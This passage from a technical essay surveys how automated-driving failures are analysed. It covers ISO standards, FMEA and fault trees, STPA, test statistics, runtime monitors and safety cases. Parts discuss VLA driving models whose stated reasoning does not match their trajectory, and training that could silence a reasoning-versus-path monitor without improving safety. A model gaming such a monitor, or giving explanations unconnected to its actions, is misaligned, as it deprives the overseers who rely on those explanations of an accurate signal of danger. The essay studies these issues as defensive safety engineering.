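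ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) adds analyses of the design, including a search for dependent failures, such as two sensors failing at once because they share a power supply. It doesn't address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken, so it doesn't cover a working detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Analysts look for these insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. The scope includes foreseeable misuse and remote operators whose decisions could create a hazard, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

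ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of the car that use AI, but leaves the hazard analysis to those two standards. The analyst starts from the safety requirements that result from that analysis, looks for weaknesses in the model and its training data that could cause the car to violate them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

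ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), applies to the whole driving system in cars that drive themselves under set conditions, whether or not a person must take over on request. It covers design, testing and the period after release, and the resulting evidence goes into a safety case.

| Failure | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cracked lens blurs the camera image | ISO 26262 | A part is broken |
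| A working detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The detector's performance is limited |
| Causal confusion, or a hallucination that changes the path | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The model learned the wrong thing |
| Uber's software suppresses emergency braking for a second | ISO 21448 | The software did what its designers specified |
| Stickers hide a stop sign | ISO/SAE 21434 | The cause is an attack |
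| A VLA's text contradicts a safe path | Unclear | Nobody is in danger unless something relies on the text |

The first five rows would also matter to an analyst working with ISO/TS 5083, which deals with the car as a whole.

None of the four documents mentions VLAs in its scope statement. A VLA in a production car would still fall under them, because ISO 21448 applies to any function that relies on complex sensors and algorithms to understand its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general but, according to ISO, does not detail particular methods. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the standards lack provisions specific to foundation models, the large pretrained networks on which VLAs are built. An analyst can therefore use the existing documents to classify a VLA's missed pedestrian, but has little guidance on reasoning that doesn't control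 the trajectory.

That may change, because all four documents are due for revision. ISO 26262 is still in its second edition, from December 2018. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* has a twelve-week ballot starting on 14 October 2026, but Part 9, which contains the safety analyses, was still a working draft when ISO closed a round of comments in March. British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) estimated that the third edition would be published around the end of 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition needs to cover.

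A working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 has been under study since July 2026, according to ISO. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, although it lists two preliminary projects to replace that document as abandoned.

### FMEA and fault trees in steps

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and works towards the harm. In its usual form, the engineer does the following:

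1. List the parts and what each is supposed to do.
2. Ask how each part could fail, using guidewords such as "missing value", "incorrect value" or "too late".
3. Work out what each failure would do to the car, and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. List the possible causes, and rate from 1 to 10 how often the failure occurs.
5. List the existing checks, and rate the difficulty of detection from 1 (almost certain to be caught) to 10 (practically undetectable).
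6. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), start with the highest numbers, and rate again after the repairs.

Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. For the pedestrian behind the van, the top event is "the car hits her". An OR gate below it joins events that would each be enough to cause the collision: the planned path doesn't stop the car in time, or the brakes don't slow the car as planned. The engineer then breaks the unsafe path down into a missed detection, a wrong forecast or a bad planning decision, and continues until the events are simple enough to assess.

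An AND gate joins events that must occur together to cause a failure. The misclassified impact and the map error in the Cruise collision belong under an AND gate, because correcting either would probably have kept the car from moving off.

If two events are independent and have probabilities p and q, the gates give

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

AND: p · q

Suppose a planner proposes a path through a pedestrian once in 10,000 scenes, and a separate check approves one in 100 of those paths. If the two failures are independent, both occur together once in a million scenes. But if half of the planner's bad paths come from pedestrians missing from its object list, and the check uses the same list, the check will approve all of those paths and the combined failure will occur about once in 20,000 scenes. A fault tree that omits this shared cause would understate the risk by a factor of about 50.

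Both methods suit systems whose parts can be analysed one at a time. In a modular car, a pedestrian missing from the object list is a definite state of one part, and an engineer can trace its effect through the logs. Pitale and colleagues give three reasons why this is harder with a large neural network. Information about the pedestrian is spread across many internal numbers, so a failure is a statistical deviation rather than a switch from working to broken. Millions of parameters interact, so there is no clear chain from cause to effect. The network's behaviour also depends on preceding inputs, so the same part may work in one scene and fail in the next.

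The claim that traceable causes do not exist in such models is too strong. KAIST researchers traced one when they edited Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning and its trajectory shifted. But each causal link takes an experiment to establish, and an engineer can't tell from an average shift in trajectory which gate to draw in a fault tree.

### HySAFE-AI's reference architecture and ratings

*HySAFE-AI* adapts both methods to end-to-end driving. A traditional fault tree would show the whole network as a single box, so the paper first describes a reference architecture in enough detail to analyse its parts. The architecture combines features of GenAD and GAIA-2, two published models that generate video of possible driving scenes. All five authors work for NVIDIA, and two of them also wrote *Lost in Fog*.

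An encoder compresses the camera images into a smaller set of numbers called latents. A denoiser, built on a type of image network called a U-Net, starts from noisy latents and refines them step by step into a prediction of how the scene will develop. A decoder can turn this prediction back into video. A small planner uses the internal features to compute a trajectory, for example as six points. The system can also take text, such as a driving instruction, but it produces no written reasoning, so it isn't a VLA in the sense used here.

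For each part, the hazard analysis maps a general AI failure to a standard guideword and describes how it would appear in traffic. Hallucination is classed as "incorrect value" and appears as a phantom pedestrian in the predicted scene. A failure to understand movement over time is classed as "incorrect value/timing" and appears as a wrong forecast of another car's path. Some failures come from quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits so it can run on cheaper hardware. The lost precision can cause the system to detect obstacles that aren't there or miss the edge of the road.

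The mapping lets a safety team keep its existing forms, but the guidewords separate the failures poorly, since "incorrect value" appears in six of the eight rows. Some rows also describe causes instead of failure modes. For example, an outdated training set is a reason for missing an e-scooter. Hallucination appears twice, once with quantisation as the cause and once without, so two engineers could file the same phantom pedestrian in different rows.

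The ratings in the table are the researchers' own. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection.

| Part and failure | S | O | D | RPN | Mitigation | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser: hallucination caused by quantisation | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | Monitor adjusted for quantisation | 63 |
| Temporal attention: wrong forecast of movement | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | Checks that trajectories are consistent | 63 |
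| Training data: out of date | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | Continual learning from new cases | 54 |
| Denoiser: hallucination | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | Estimates of the network's uncertainty | 54 |
| U-Net: road edges missed because of quantisation | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | Training that simulates quantisation | 50 |
| Planner: physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | Safety function | 50 |
| Text input: misunderstood instruction | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | Learned check of path against instruction | 50 |
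| Training data: corrupted | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | Data cleaning | 40 |

The highest product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings is 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. Two rows share this value, although the paper's text names only the quantised denoiser as the highest. The denoiser's severity is 9 because a phantom obstacle can trigger an emergency manoeuvre, its occurrence is 7 because unfamiliar inputs are common, and its detection rating is 4 because the invented object can look plausible. Mitigation lowers the detection rating to 1 and the product to 9 × 7 × 1 = 63.

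Several of the mitigations are parts of a redesigned system, in which a policy monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions. A safety evaluator rejects trajectories that break rules or the laws of physics, and an arbitrator picks the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. In the fault tree, failures that could each have caused harm alone now do so only if the checks fail too. The checks protect less if they share inputs with the planner, as in the calculation above. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation could slow the car's reactions.

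### Problems with the ratings

The last row of the table is the most questionable. Corrupted training data have the maximum severity of 10 but the lowest priority number, 80. All four failures rated 10 for severity rank below all four rated 9. Corrupted data rank last partly because of their low detection rating. But if a wrongly calibrated sensor recorded the training data, it may also have recorded the test data, and the tests would then not reveal the error. With a detection rating of 8, corrupted data would score 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 and move to the top.

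Pitale and colleagues state that the ratings are expert judgement, and they explain only the ratings for the three highest values. Nobody could have counted how often the failures occur, because the reference architecture is a composite made for analysis rather than a real car.

The ratings after mitigation are even less convincing. Severity and occurrence stay the same in every row, while detection always drops to 1. But training that simulates quantisation makes errors rarer without helping to detect them, so it should lower the occurrence rating instead. A detection rating of 1 is also optimistic for a monitor based on uncertainty. The confidence score that Mammen and colleagues computed for Alpamayo 1.5 barely separated correct answers from wrong ones. HySAFE-AI's monitor might work much better, but the paper does not test it.

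Multiplying the ratings is also mathematically invalid as a measurement of risk, because the resulting order depends on how the grades are numbered. Each rating is a rank, so a severity of 10 is worse than 9, but nobody has established by how much. Relabelling the worst severity grade as 12 would leave every judgement unchanged, but missed road edges would then score 12 × 5 × 3 = 180 instead of 150 and overtake hallucination, at 162.

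I think the scores in an FMEA table are useful for setting priorities, but not for measuring how much a mitigation reduces risk. A team with eight problems has to start somewhere, and a rough order is better than none. Corrupted data scored low but still received a mitigation, as every row did. However, a fall in score from 252 to 63 does not mean that the risk fell by three quarters, and a safety case shouldn't cite it as evidence that it did.

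Putting severity first avoids part of the problem. The engineer could require a safety measure for every failure with a severity rating of 9 or 10, whatever its other ratings, and use occurrence and then detection only to decide the order of work. The 2019 FMEA handbook from the American and German car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA also puts severity first, followed by occurrence and then detection, and replaces the RPN with a lookup table of high, medium and low priorities.

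Under the simple rule, all eight failures in the HySAFE-AI table need a measure, and they rank in the same order as under the RPN. The rankings can differ after mitigation, because under the simple rule a better detection rating cannot move a potentially fatal failure out of the top group. Ranking 10 above 9 would be a mistake, since it would put corrupted data and the other three failures rated 10 ahead of the rest because of a one-point difference in expert judgement.

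### Two illustrative rows

*HySAFE-AI* lists causal confusion among the main challenges of end-to-end driving but has no row for it in its table. The table also omits reasoning-action decoupling, because the reference architecture does not output reasoning. The entries below illustrate what an analyst would have to decide and are not from the paper.

| Entry | Causal confusion | Reasoning-action decoupling |
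|---|---|---|
| Part | Planner trained by imitation | Action head of a VLA |
| Guideword | Missing value: no braking command | Incorrect value: the path contradicts the text |
| In traffic | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the cue it relies on is absent | The text announces a stop, the path continues, and a monitor that reads only the text approves it |
| Severity | 10, because the failure can kill | 9, because the monitor relies on the text |
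| Occurrence | 5, because simulations show the problem but nobody has a rate for the road | 7, because Alpamayo 1.5's path often ended on the side opposite the one it announced, though that test may overstate the problem |
| Detection | 8, because a confused policy usually scores well on recordings | 5, because a program can compare text and path, but only editing the text shows whether the path depends on it |
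| RPN | 400 | 315 |

Both numbers are higher than any in the original table, mainly because of their detection ratings. With a detection rating of 4, the highest in the original table, they would be 200 and 252, so the comparison doesn't show that these failures are more dangerous than a phantom pedestrian.

The analyst also can't rate the severity of decoupling from the action head alone, because it depends on what the rest of the system does with the text. If the car only stores the text in a log, a contradiction might have a severity of 3, which gives an RPN of 105. A table that goes through the parts one by one makes this dependence easy to overlook.

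### Starting from the unsafe action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, starts from what a controller does to the system. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao et al., 2024) cites studies showing that engineers have applied STPA to fully automated cars since at least 2017. ISO/PAS 8800 also includes an STPA example in an annex.

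The analyst first states the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who controls what and which feedback each controller receives. For a robotaxi, it might show the driving system controlling the car, a remote operator supervising the driving system, and the company setting rules for both. The analyst then goes through every control action and asks when it would be unsafe. For braking, the four standard questions could give these answers:

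| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the action is missing? | The car doesn't brake with a pedestrian in its path |
| What if it happens when it shouldn't? | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| What if the timing is wrong? | The car starts braking half a second too late |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The car releases the brakes before the pedestrian has left its path |

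The analyst turns each unsafe case into a constraint, such as "the car must stay stopped until the pedestrian has left its path", and waits until the last step to look for scenarios that could break it, including wrong beliefs about the scene, bad rules, delays and commands that the car doesn't carry out.

The analyst can therefore identify the unsafe action and write the constraint without knowing which layer failed, so the table is the same for a modular car, an end-to-end network and a VLA. For the Cruise robotaxi, "pulls over with a person under the car" is an unsafe action whether the error is in tracking, in the map or inside a single network. The resulting constraint is that the car must not move after a collision until it has located everyone, which resembles the precaution Koopman proposed after the crash.

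STPA can also include people and organisations, which the pipeline layers leave out. An analyst who had modelled the operator in the Tempe crash as a controller would have had to ask what happens if she doesn't brake while Uber's software is suppressing braking.

STPA is less helpful for choosing repairs. The requirement "the car must brake in time" applies equally when fog impairs the lidar and when a policy has learned the wrong cue, but the first may need another sensor and the second needs different training. The analyst uses the failure classes as a checklist when looking for scenarios, and the analysis omits any scenario that nobody thinks of. STPA also doesn't estimate how often failures occur, so a team needs another way to decide what to repair first. Pitale and colleagues judge that the approach in a 2025 study, which applied STPA to advanced AI systems, is less suited to finding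 failure modes inside opaque models.

Analysts using this method can easily miss reasoning-action decoupling, because a car that brakes correctly but outputs a false reason for braking has done nothing unsafe. They will find the problem only if they draw the text in the diagram as feedback to a monitor, a remote operator or an engineer, and ask what each would do if the text were wrong.

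## Failure classes in testing, operating limits, monitoring and safety cases

A hazard analysis gives an engineer a list of failure classes in rough order of priority. Each class needs a test that could expose it. The results help the developer decide where the car may drive, which alarms it needs, what training data to add and whether to release it.

### From a failure class to a test

In one example, the system fails to detect a half-hidden pedestrian, and the triggering condition is a person who steps out from behind a parked van. The engineer varies whatever could make the pedestrian harder to detect or leave the vehicle less time to react, such as her clothing and walking speed, the height of the van and the distance at which she appears.

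The engineer should set the pass criterion before the runs, because awkward results are tempting to excuse afterwards. A car at 50 km/h can't stop in time for a pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead, so the criterion for those runs could be that hard braking starts within half a second, rather than no contact.

Finally, the engineer counts the failures in total and for each setting. If all three failures in 300 runs involved pedestrians in dark coats, the system may have trouble with dark clothing.

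The failure class determines what to vary and what to keep the same:

| Failure class | Vary | Keep the same | The run fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | How visible the pedestrian is | Her path and the car's speed | The car brakes too late |
| Causal confusion | The suspected cue, such as the speed reading | The objects in the scene | The braking follows the cue |
| Hallucination | The quality of the image | The real scene | The text names something the image doesn't show |
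| Reasoning-action decoupling | The decision in the text | The images and the random seed | The path stays the same |

Even five variables with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so testers have to select which scenarios to test. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives thirty representative scenarios from accident datasets and existing benchmarks. It also concludes that the field still lacks standardised benchmarks and traceable validation evidence.

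### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a car completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A car that failed in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. One failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

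For a car on public roads, showing that the failure rate is below 1% is a weak result. If a fleet meets this situation 1,000 times a day, the test can't rule out ten failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure, which is only practical in simulation.

The bound also holds only for the kind of situation that the engineer sampled. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten street scenes with 30 small variations each. If the result depends mostly on the scene, the engineer has really run ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26%. A set without night scenes provides no evidence about driving at night. A set of deliberately difficult scenes has the opposite problem, because it may overstate the failure rate on ordinary roads. To estimate that rate, the developer has to weight each result:

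failure rate on the road = Σ (share of encounters under condition i) · (failure rate under condition i)

The shares have to come from road data, since the test itself can't provide them.

The 1% bound no longer applies if the car fails twice in the 300 scenes and passes them all only after the developer retrains it. The developer chose the new version because it passed those scenes, so the developer needs new scenes to test whether the repair works more generally.

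### Separate limits for lane keeping and stop signals

Engineers can find the point at which a system becomes unreliable by increasing a disturbance step by step, and then write that limit into the ODD. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this for NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 in *When and How Severely*, using the 15,968 pairings of a recorded clip with a disturbance from *Lost in Fog*. They sorted 1,558 of the 1,996 clips by manoeuvre and calculated a separate noise limit for each manoeuvre.

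The limit is the strongest of the four noise levels (10 to 70) at which the average ADE stays within 15% of its value on clean images. To measure severity, the researchers used a statistical model to divide the trajectory shifts into six bands, using only the runs in which the disturbance had changed the model's explanation. In the top two bands, the typical shifts were about 9.5 and 15.5 metres per point.

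| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | Changed-explanation cases in the top two bands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0 |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3 |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8 |
| Junction | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8 |

Responses to stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping but have four times the share of severe cases. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the kind of decision involved. A traffic light is distinct enough to remain recognizable in a lot of noise, but if the model misjudges it, the car drives on and is soon far from where it would have stopped. Errors in lane keeping are usually small drifts. A developer who knew both the noise tolerance and the share of severe cases could have the car slow down earlier before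 traffic lights when its images become noisy. They would not see the need for this from a single noise limit for all driving.

The limits are less certain than they look in the table. Testing stopped at 70, so the true limits for four of the manoeuvres may be higher. The intervals for lane keeping and stop signals overlap, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, stop signals reached a limit of 70 in only 56% of the samples.

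The combined limit for all manoeuvres is a noise strength of 50. It narrowly missed 70, where the average error was 2.214 metres and the 15% budget allowed 2.209. A budget of 15.3% would have raised the combined limit to 70, and no single manoeuvre could have had a higher limit. The researchers report that the combined and separate limits still differ with a budget of 20%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

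A percentage budget also allows more extra error on manoeuvres that the model already handles badly. On clean images, the ADE was 1.31 metres for lane keeping and 2.47 metres for stop signals, so the budget allowed 0.20 and 0.37 metres of extra error respectively. This may explain part of the difference between their limits.

The severity figures measure displacement instead of collisions, so a car that stops at a green light can have the same severity as one that runs a red light. The figures also cover only runs in which the explanation changed. According to the paper's counts, this happened in about 26% of lane-keeping runs and 25% of stop-signal runs. By that measure, failures were about as common at stop signals as in lane keeping, although the researchers describe stop-signal failures as rare.

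A noise limit can't replace a weather limit, because fog had the largest effect on stop signals and passing, even though both tolerated the strongest noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call their analysis exploratory and name tests on a second model and a second dataset as the next step.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A car can stay within an operating limit only if it can measure the relevant condition while driving. A runtime monitor is software that measures such conditions or looks directly for signs of a failure. Which monitor helps depends on the failure class.

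Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, so it suits failures in sensing and perception. One such monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image x into a small set of numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error

e = ‖x − x̂‖²

suggests an unfamiliar scene. Engineers can set the alarm threshold so that only about 5% of normal images exceed it. A dirty lens may trigger the alarm. Causal confusion on an ordinary street won't, because nothing in the image is unusual.

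Physical checks, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, apply rules of motion to the car and its surroundings. A simpler check raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area that the car could reach within two seconds, which is 28 metres long at 50 km/h. Such a check does not depend on why the system chose a dangerous path, so it can catch planning failures, causal confusion and some attacks. But if it uses the planner's object list, it will overlook any pedestrian missing from that list.

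The third kind of monitor compares a VLA's reasoning with its trajectory. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* on 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, which they generated in AlpaSim and labelled by hand. They rejected a third of the explanations as unreliable, usually because the images didn't support a stated reason. Explanations involving lane keeping were sound in 61 of 75 cases, but those involving lane changes in only 16 of 42. Of the remaining 100 pairs, 26 had a trajectory that didn't match the explanation, and 9 had an unsafe trajectory.

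In the better monitors, a second AI model grades how well the text matches the planned positions on a scale from 1 to 5, and a grade of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The first version of this monitor made errors on curves. In one scene, the text described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin. The path matched this description, moving from one metre right of the lane centre to half a metre left of it. But because the road bent right, the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

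The researchers therefore added the car's position relative to the lane, which improved the results with all four judges. With the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane data, it detected 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms.

Detecting an unsafe trajectory is a different task from detecting a mismatch. The table compares four monitors on the 9 unsafe and 91 safe trajectories.

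| Monitor | Unsafe paths detected (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 |
| Two-second check | 4 | 33 |
| Text and path, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 7 | 18 |
| Text and path, Jev 1.14 as judge | 7 | 38 |

Of the 18 false alarms with Opus, 14 were real mismatches, but the path was safe. Even a perfect mismatch detector would have raised 19 false alarms here and missed the two unsafe paths that matched their text.

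The result of seven out of nine also comes from a small sample, and its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 97%. The monitor detected 7 of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. The comparison with the other monitors is also rough, because Yu and colleagues chose them as simple reference points and AlpaSim lacks some of the data that stronger monitors need.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on the road, where unsafe plans are much rarer than nine in a hundred. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct. With a small judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

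Slow verdicts are another obstacle. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, the median verdict took 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each grade instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second but raised far more false alarms. The researchers didn't measure the delay with Opus.

The monitor also depended on people to remove the unreliable explanations beforehand, which a car can't do. The 50 pairs they removed contained 8 more unsafe trajectories.

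### If the reasoning does not cause the action

The evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 suggests that its text sometimes has no effect on its path. Comparing the two can still be useful, as comparing a camera with a radar is, because when two outputs that usually agree suddenly differ, at least one is probably wrong. In Yu and colleagues' data, 27% of the trajectories that didn't match the text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. This association could hold even if the text never influenced the path.

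A monitor that compares the model's text with its planned path works better when the two are partly independent. If the text correctly mentions a cyclist whom the action head has ignored, the mismatch reveals the error. If the path always followed the text, the monitor would never raise an alarm, even when the text was wrong. But the text and the path rely on the same vision network, so a pedestrian it misses will be absent from both, and the monitor will find no mismatch.

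An alarm doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. If the text was false but the plan was safe, braking hard in response to the alarm interrupts a safe manoeuvre. The response should therefore depend on how clear the mismatch is. When Yu and colleagues counted only the lowest grade as an alarm, 77% to 88% of the alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but the monitor detected only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. They suggest reserving disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, for this strict setting and using a looser setting to mark plans for later review.

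Training can also weaken the signal, because rewarding agreement between reasoning and trajectory may stop the alarms without making the driving safer. Yu and colleagues cite a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Developers who rely on such a monitor should check after each round of training that mismatches still predict danger.

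### Turning classified failures into training data

Developers can also use failures to train the model. Three recent methods classify each failure and then choose training data based on its class, but they classify failures differently.

*CorrectAD* sorts failures by cause. A vision-language model analyzes a case where the planned path leads to a collision, assigns it to a category such as poor visibility, and writes a request for similar scenes. A second model generates videos of them, and the planner trains on these videos together with the original data. This corrected 62.5% of the failures on nuScenes and 49.8% on a larger private dataset, and cut collision rates by 39% and 27% respectively.

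On nuScenes, UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. It stayed at 0.31% with generated videos that didn't target the failures, so the classification seems to explain the improvement. VAD's rate fell much less, from 0.22% to 0.20%. These results are open-loop, and a planner without cameras has matched the best camera-based planners on nuScenes.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, address a weakness of the training algorithm GRPO. Their method, ELF-VLA, samples eight trajectories for each scene. GRPO then scores each one relative to the group:

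advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all eight trajectories in the group crash and receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the scene. In ELF-VLA, a larger teacher model compares the failed trajectory with the human driver's path and reports whether the planning, reasoning or execution was at fault. The driving model uses this report to generate a new trajectory, which is added to the group if it succeeds.

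ELF-VLA scored 91.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, compared with 89.0 for ordinary GRPO and 89.6 for simple rule-based feedback. The share of training scenes in which every attempt failed dropped from 2.73% to 1.08%. Because the teacher had access to the human path, its feedback could help even when it attributed a failure to the wrong stage, so the gain doesn't prove that its diagnoses were right.

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo et al., 2026) avoids this uncertainty by classifying only behaviour. The simulator records when the car first hit something, what it hit and where the object was, or when and on which side the car left the road. The method then searches a collection of human trajectories for one that is safe in the same scene and close to the failed path. The model learns to produce the diagnosis and the correction, and is then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that ranks every safe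 path above every unsafe one.

RefineDrive raised the NAVSIM score of its base model from 87.7 to 91.7, but most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The model reached 91.2 without the correction stage and 91.3 with corrections but no diagnoses. The correction stage mainly improved safety. It raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 97.8 to 98.7, while the score for progress along the route fell from 88.8 to 87.2.

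| Method | Failures sorted by | Measure | Without the diagnosis | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectAD | Cause | Collision rate of UniAD | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| ELF-VLA | Stage of the task | NAVSIM score | 89.6 (rule-based feedback) | 91.0 |
| RefineDrive | Behaviour | NAVSIM score | 91.3 | 91.7 |

The diagnosis with the most reliable labels brought a small gain, perhaps because "hit a car after two seconds" gives the model little information about how to avoid the crash. However, the methods differ in their models and training, and the papers give no error margins for these scores, so a difference of 0.4 points could be due to chance. The NAVSIM scores also don't show that ELF-VLA or RefineDrive prevents collisions in closed-loop driving.

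### A safety case with one branch filled in

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Developers split a broad claim such as "the car is acceptably safe" into narrower ones, and a failure class can have its own branch of the argument.

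Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 kilometres, and the developer accepts at most one collision of this kind in 10 million kilometres. The car may then fail in at most one of 1,000 encounters. With 300 clean runs, the developer can claim only one in 100, so the branch needs either 2,700 more clean runs or a second safeguard. With a second safeguard, it could look like this:

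| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets by day, at up to 30 km/h, the car hits at most one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle |
| Argument | The main system fails in at most 1% of encounters, and a separate emergency brake prevents at least nine in ten of the resulting collisions |
| Evidence for the main system | No failures in 300 runs, sampled from encounters in recorded city driving |
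| Evidence for the brake | No failures in 30 runs with the main system's braking switched off |
| Assumption | Whatever makes the main system miss a pedestrian doesn't also hide her from the brake's sensor |
| Evidence after release | Near misses with pedestrians per 10,000 kilometres |

The assumption is the weakest part. The 30 runs give an upper bound of 10% for the brake's failure rate on typical pedestrians, but the brake has to work for pedestrians the main system misses. A tall van may hide a pedestrian from both systems. A reviewer should ask for runs in scenes where the main system has failed, even if the engineers have to search for them. If the brake fails in half of those scenes, the claimed failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200.

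A VLA's explanations, such as "slowing for the pedestrian", would count as evidence only if experiments had shown that the path depends on them.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj outline a similar branch for sensor noise. A manoeuvre passes if the noise stays below its limit and the share of severe cases stays below a ceiling. They don't set the ceiling, because someone would have to derive it from the level of risk society accepts. A safety case shows where such a number belongs but can't supply it. It also has no branch for a failure class that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep collecting data after release.

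### What UL 4600, the UN and US regulators ask for

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no driving test or minimum distance. Developers also have to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in use. Of the three sets of requirements, UL 4600 comes closest to addressing failures by layer. Its third edition, from 2023, has separate sections on sensing, perception, machine learning, prediction, planning and control, each listing problems that the safety case should address. It doesn't require a count of failures for each layer, and a developer with an end-to-end network would have to explain how the sections apply.

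The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the global version, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, document a safety case for the entire driving task, and report on safety after release. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and that the car must record safety-relevant data.

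The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027 and don't cover driver-assistance systems. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after the vote. The two dates may refer to different texts, since the forum voted on a global technical regulation and a separate UN regulation. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies the global technical regulation as No. 26. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expect Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years. The global technical regulation has no direct legal force in a country until it is adopted into national law.

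The UN rules apparently don't require failures to be classified by layer. The draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs groups the performance requirements into nominal, critical and failure situations and covers "reportable occurrences" after release. If a working detector misses a pedestrian, the miss would presumably fall under nominal or critical situations, because no part has broken.

In the United States, the main federal reporting rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency last revised substantially in June 2025. Companies must report certain crashes if the driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report the most serious crashes and can include minor ones involving automated driving systems in a monthly report. The form has fields for the place, weather, speed, injuries, what the car hit and a written description of the crash,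 but none for the pipeline layer that failed.

California's disengagement reports came closer because they gave causes, though each company described them in its own words. Federal recall reports must describe the defect, as Waymo's did for the utility pole crash, but they exist only for failures that lead to a recall.
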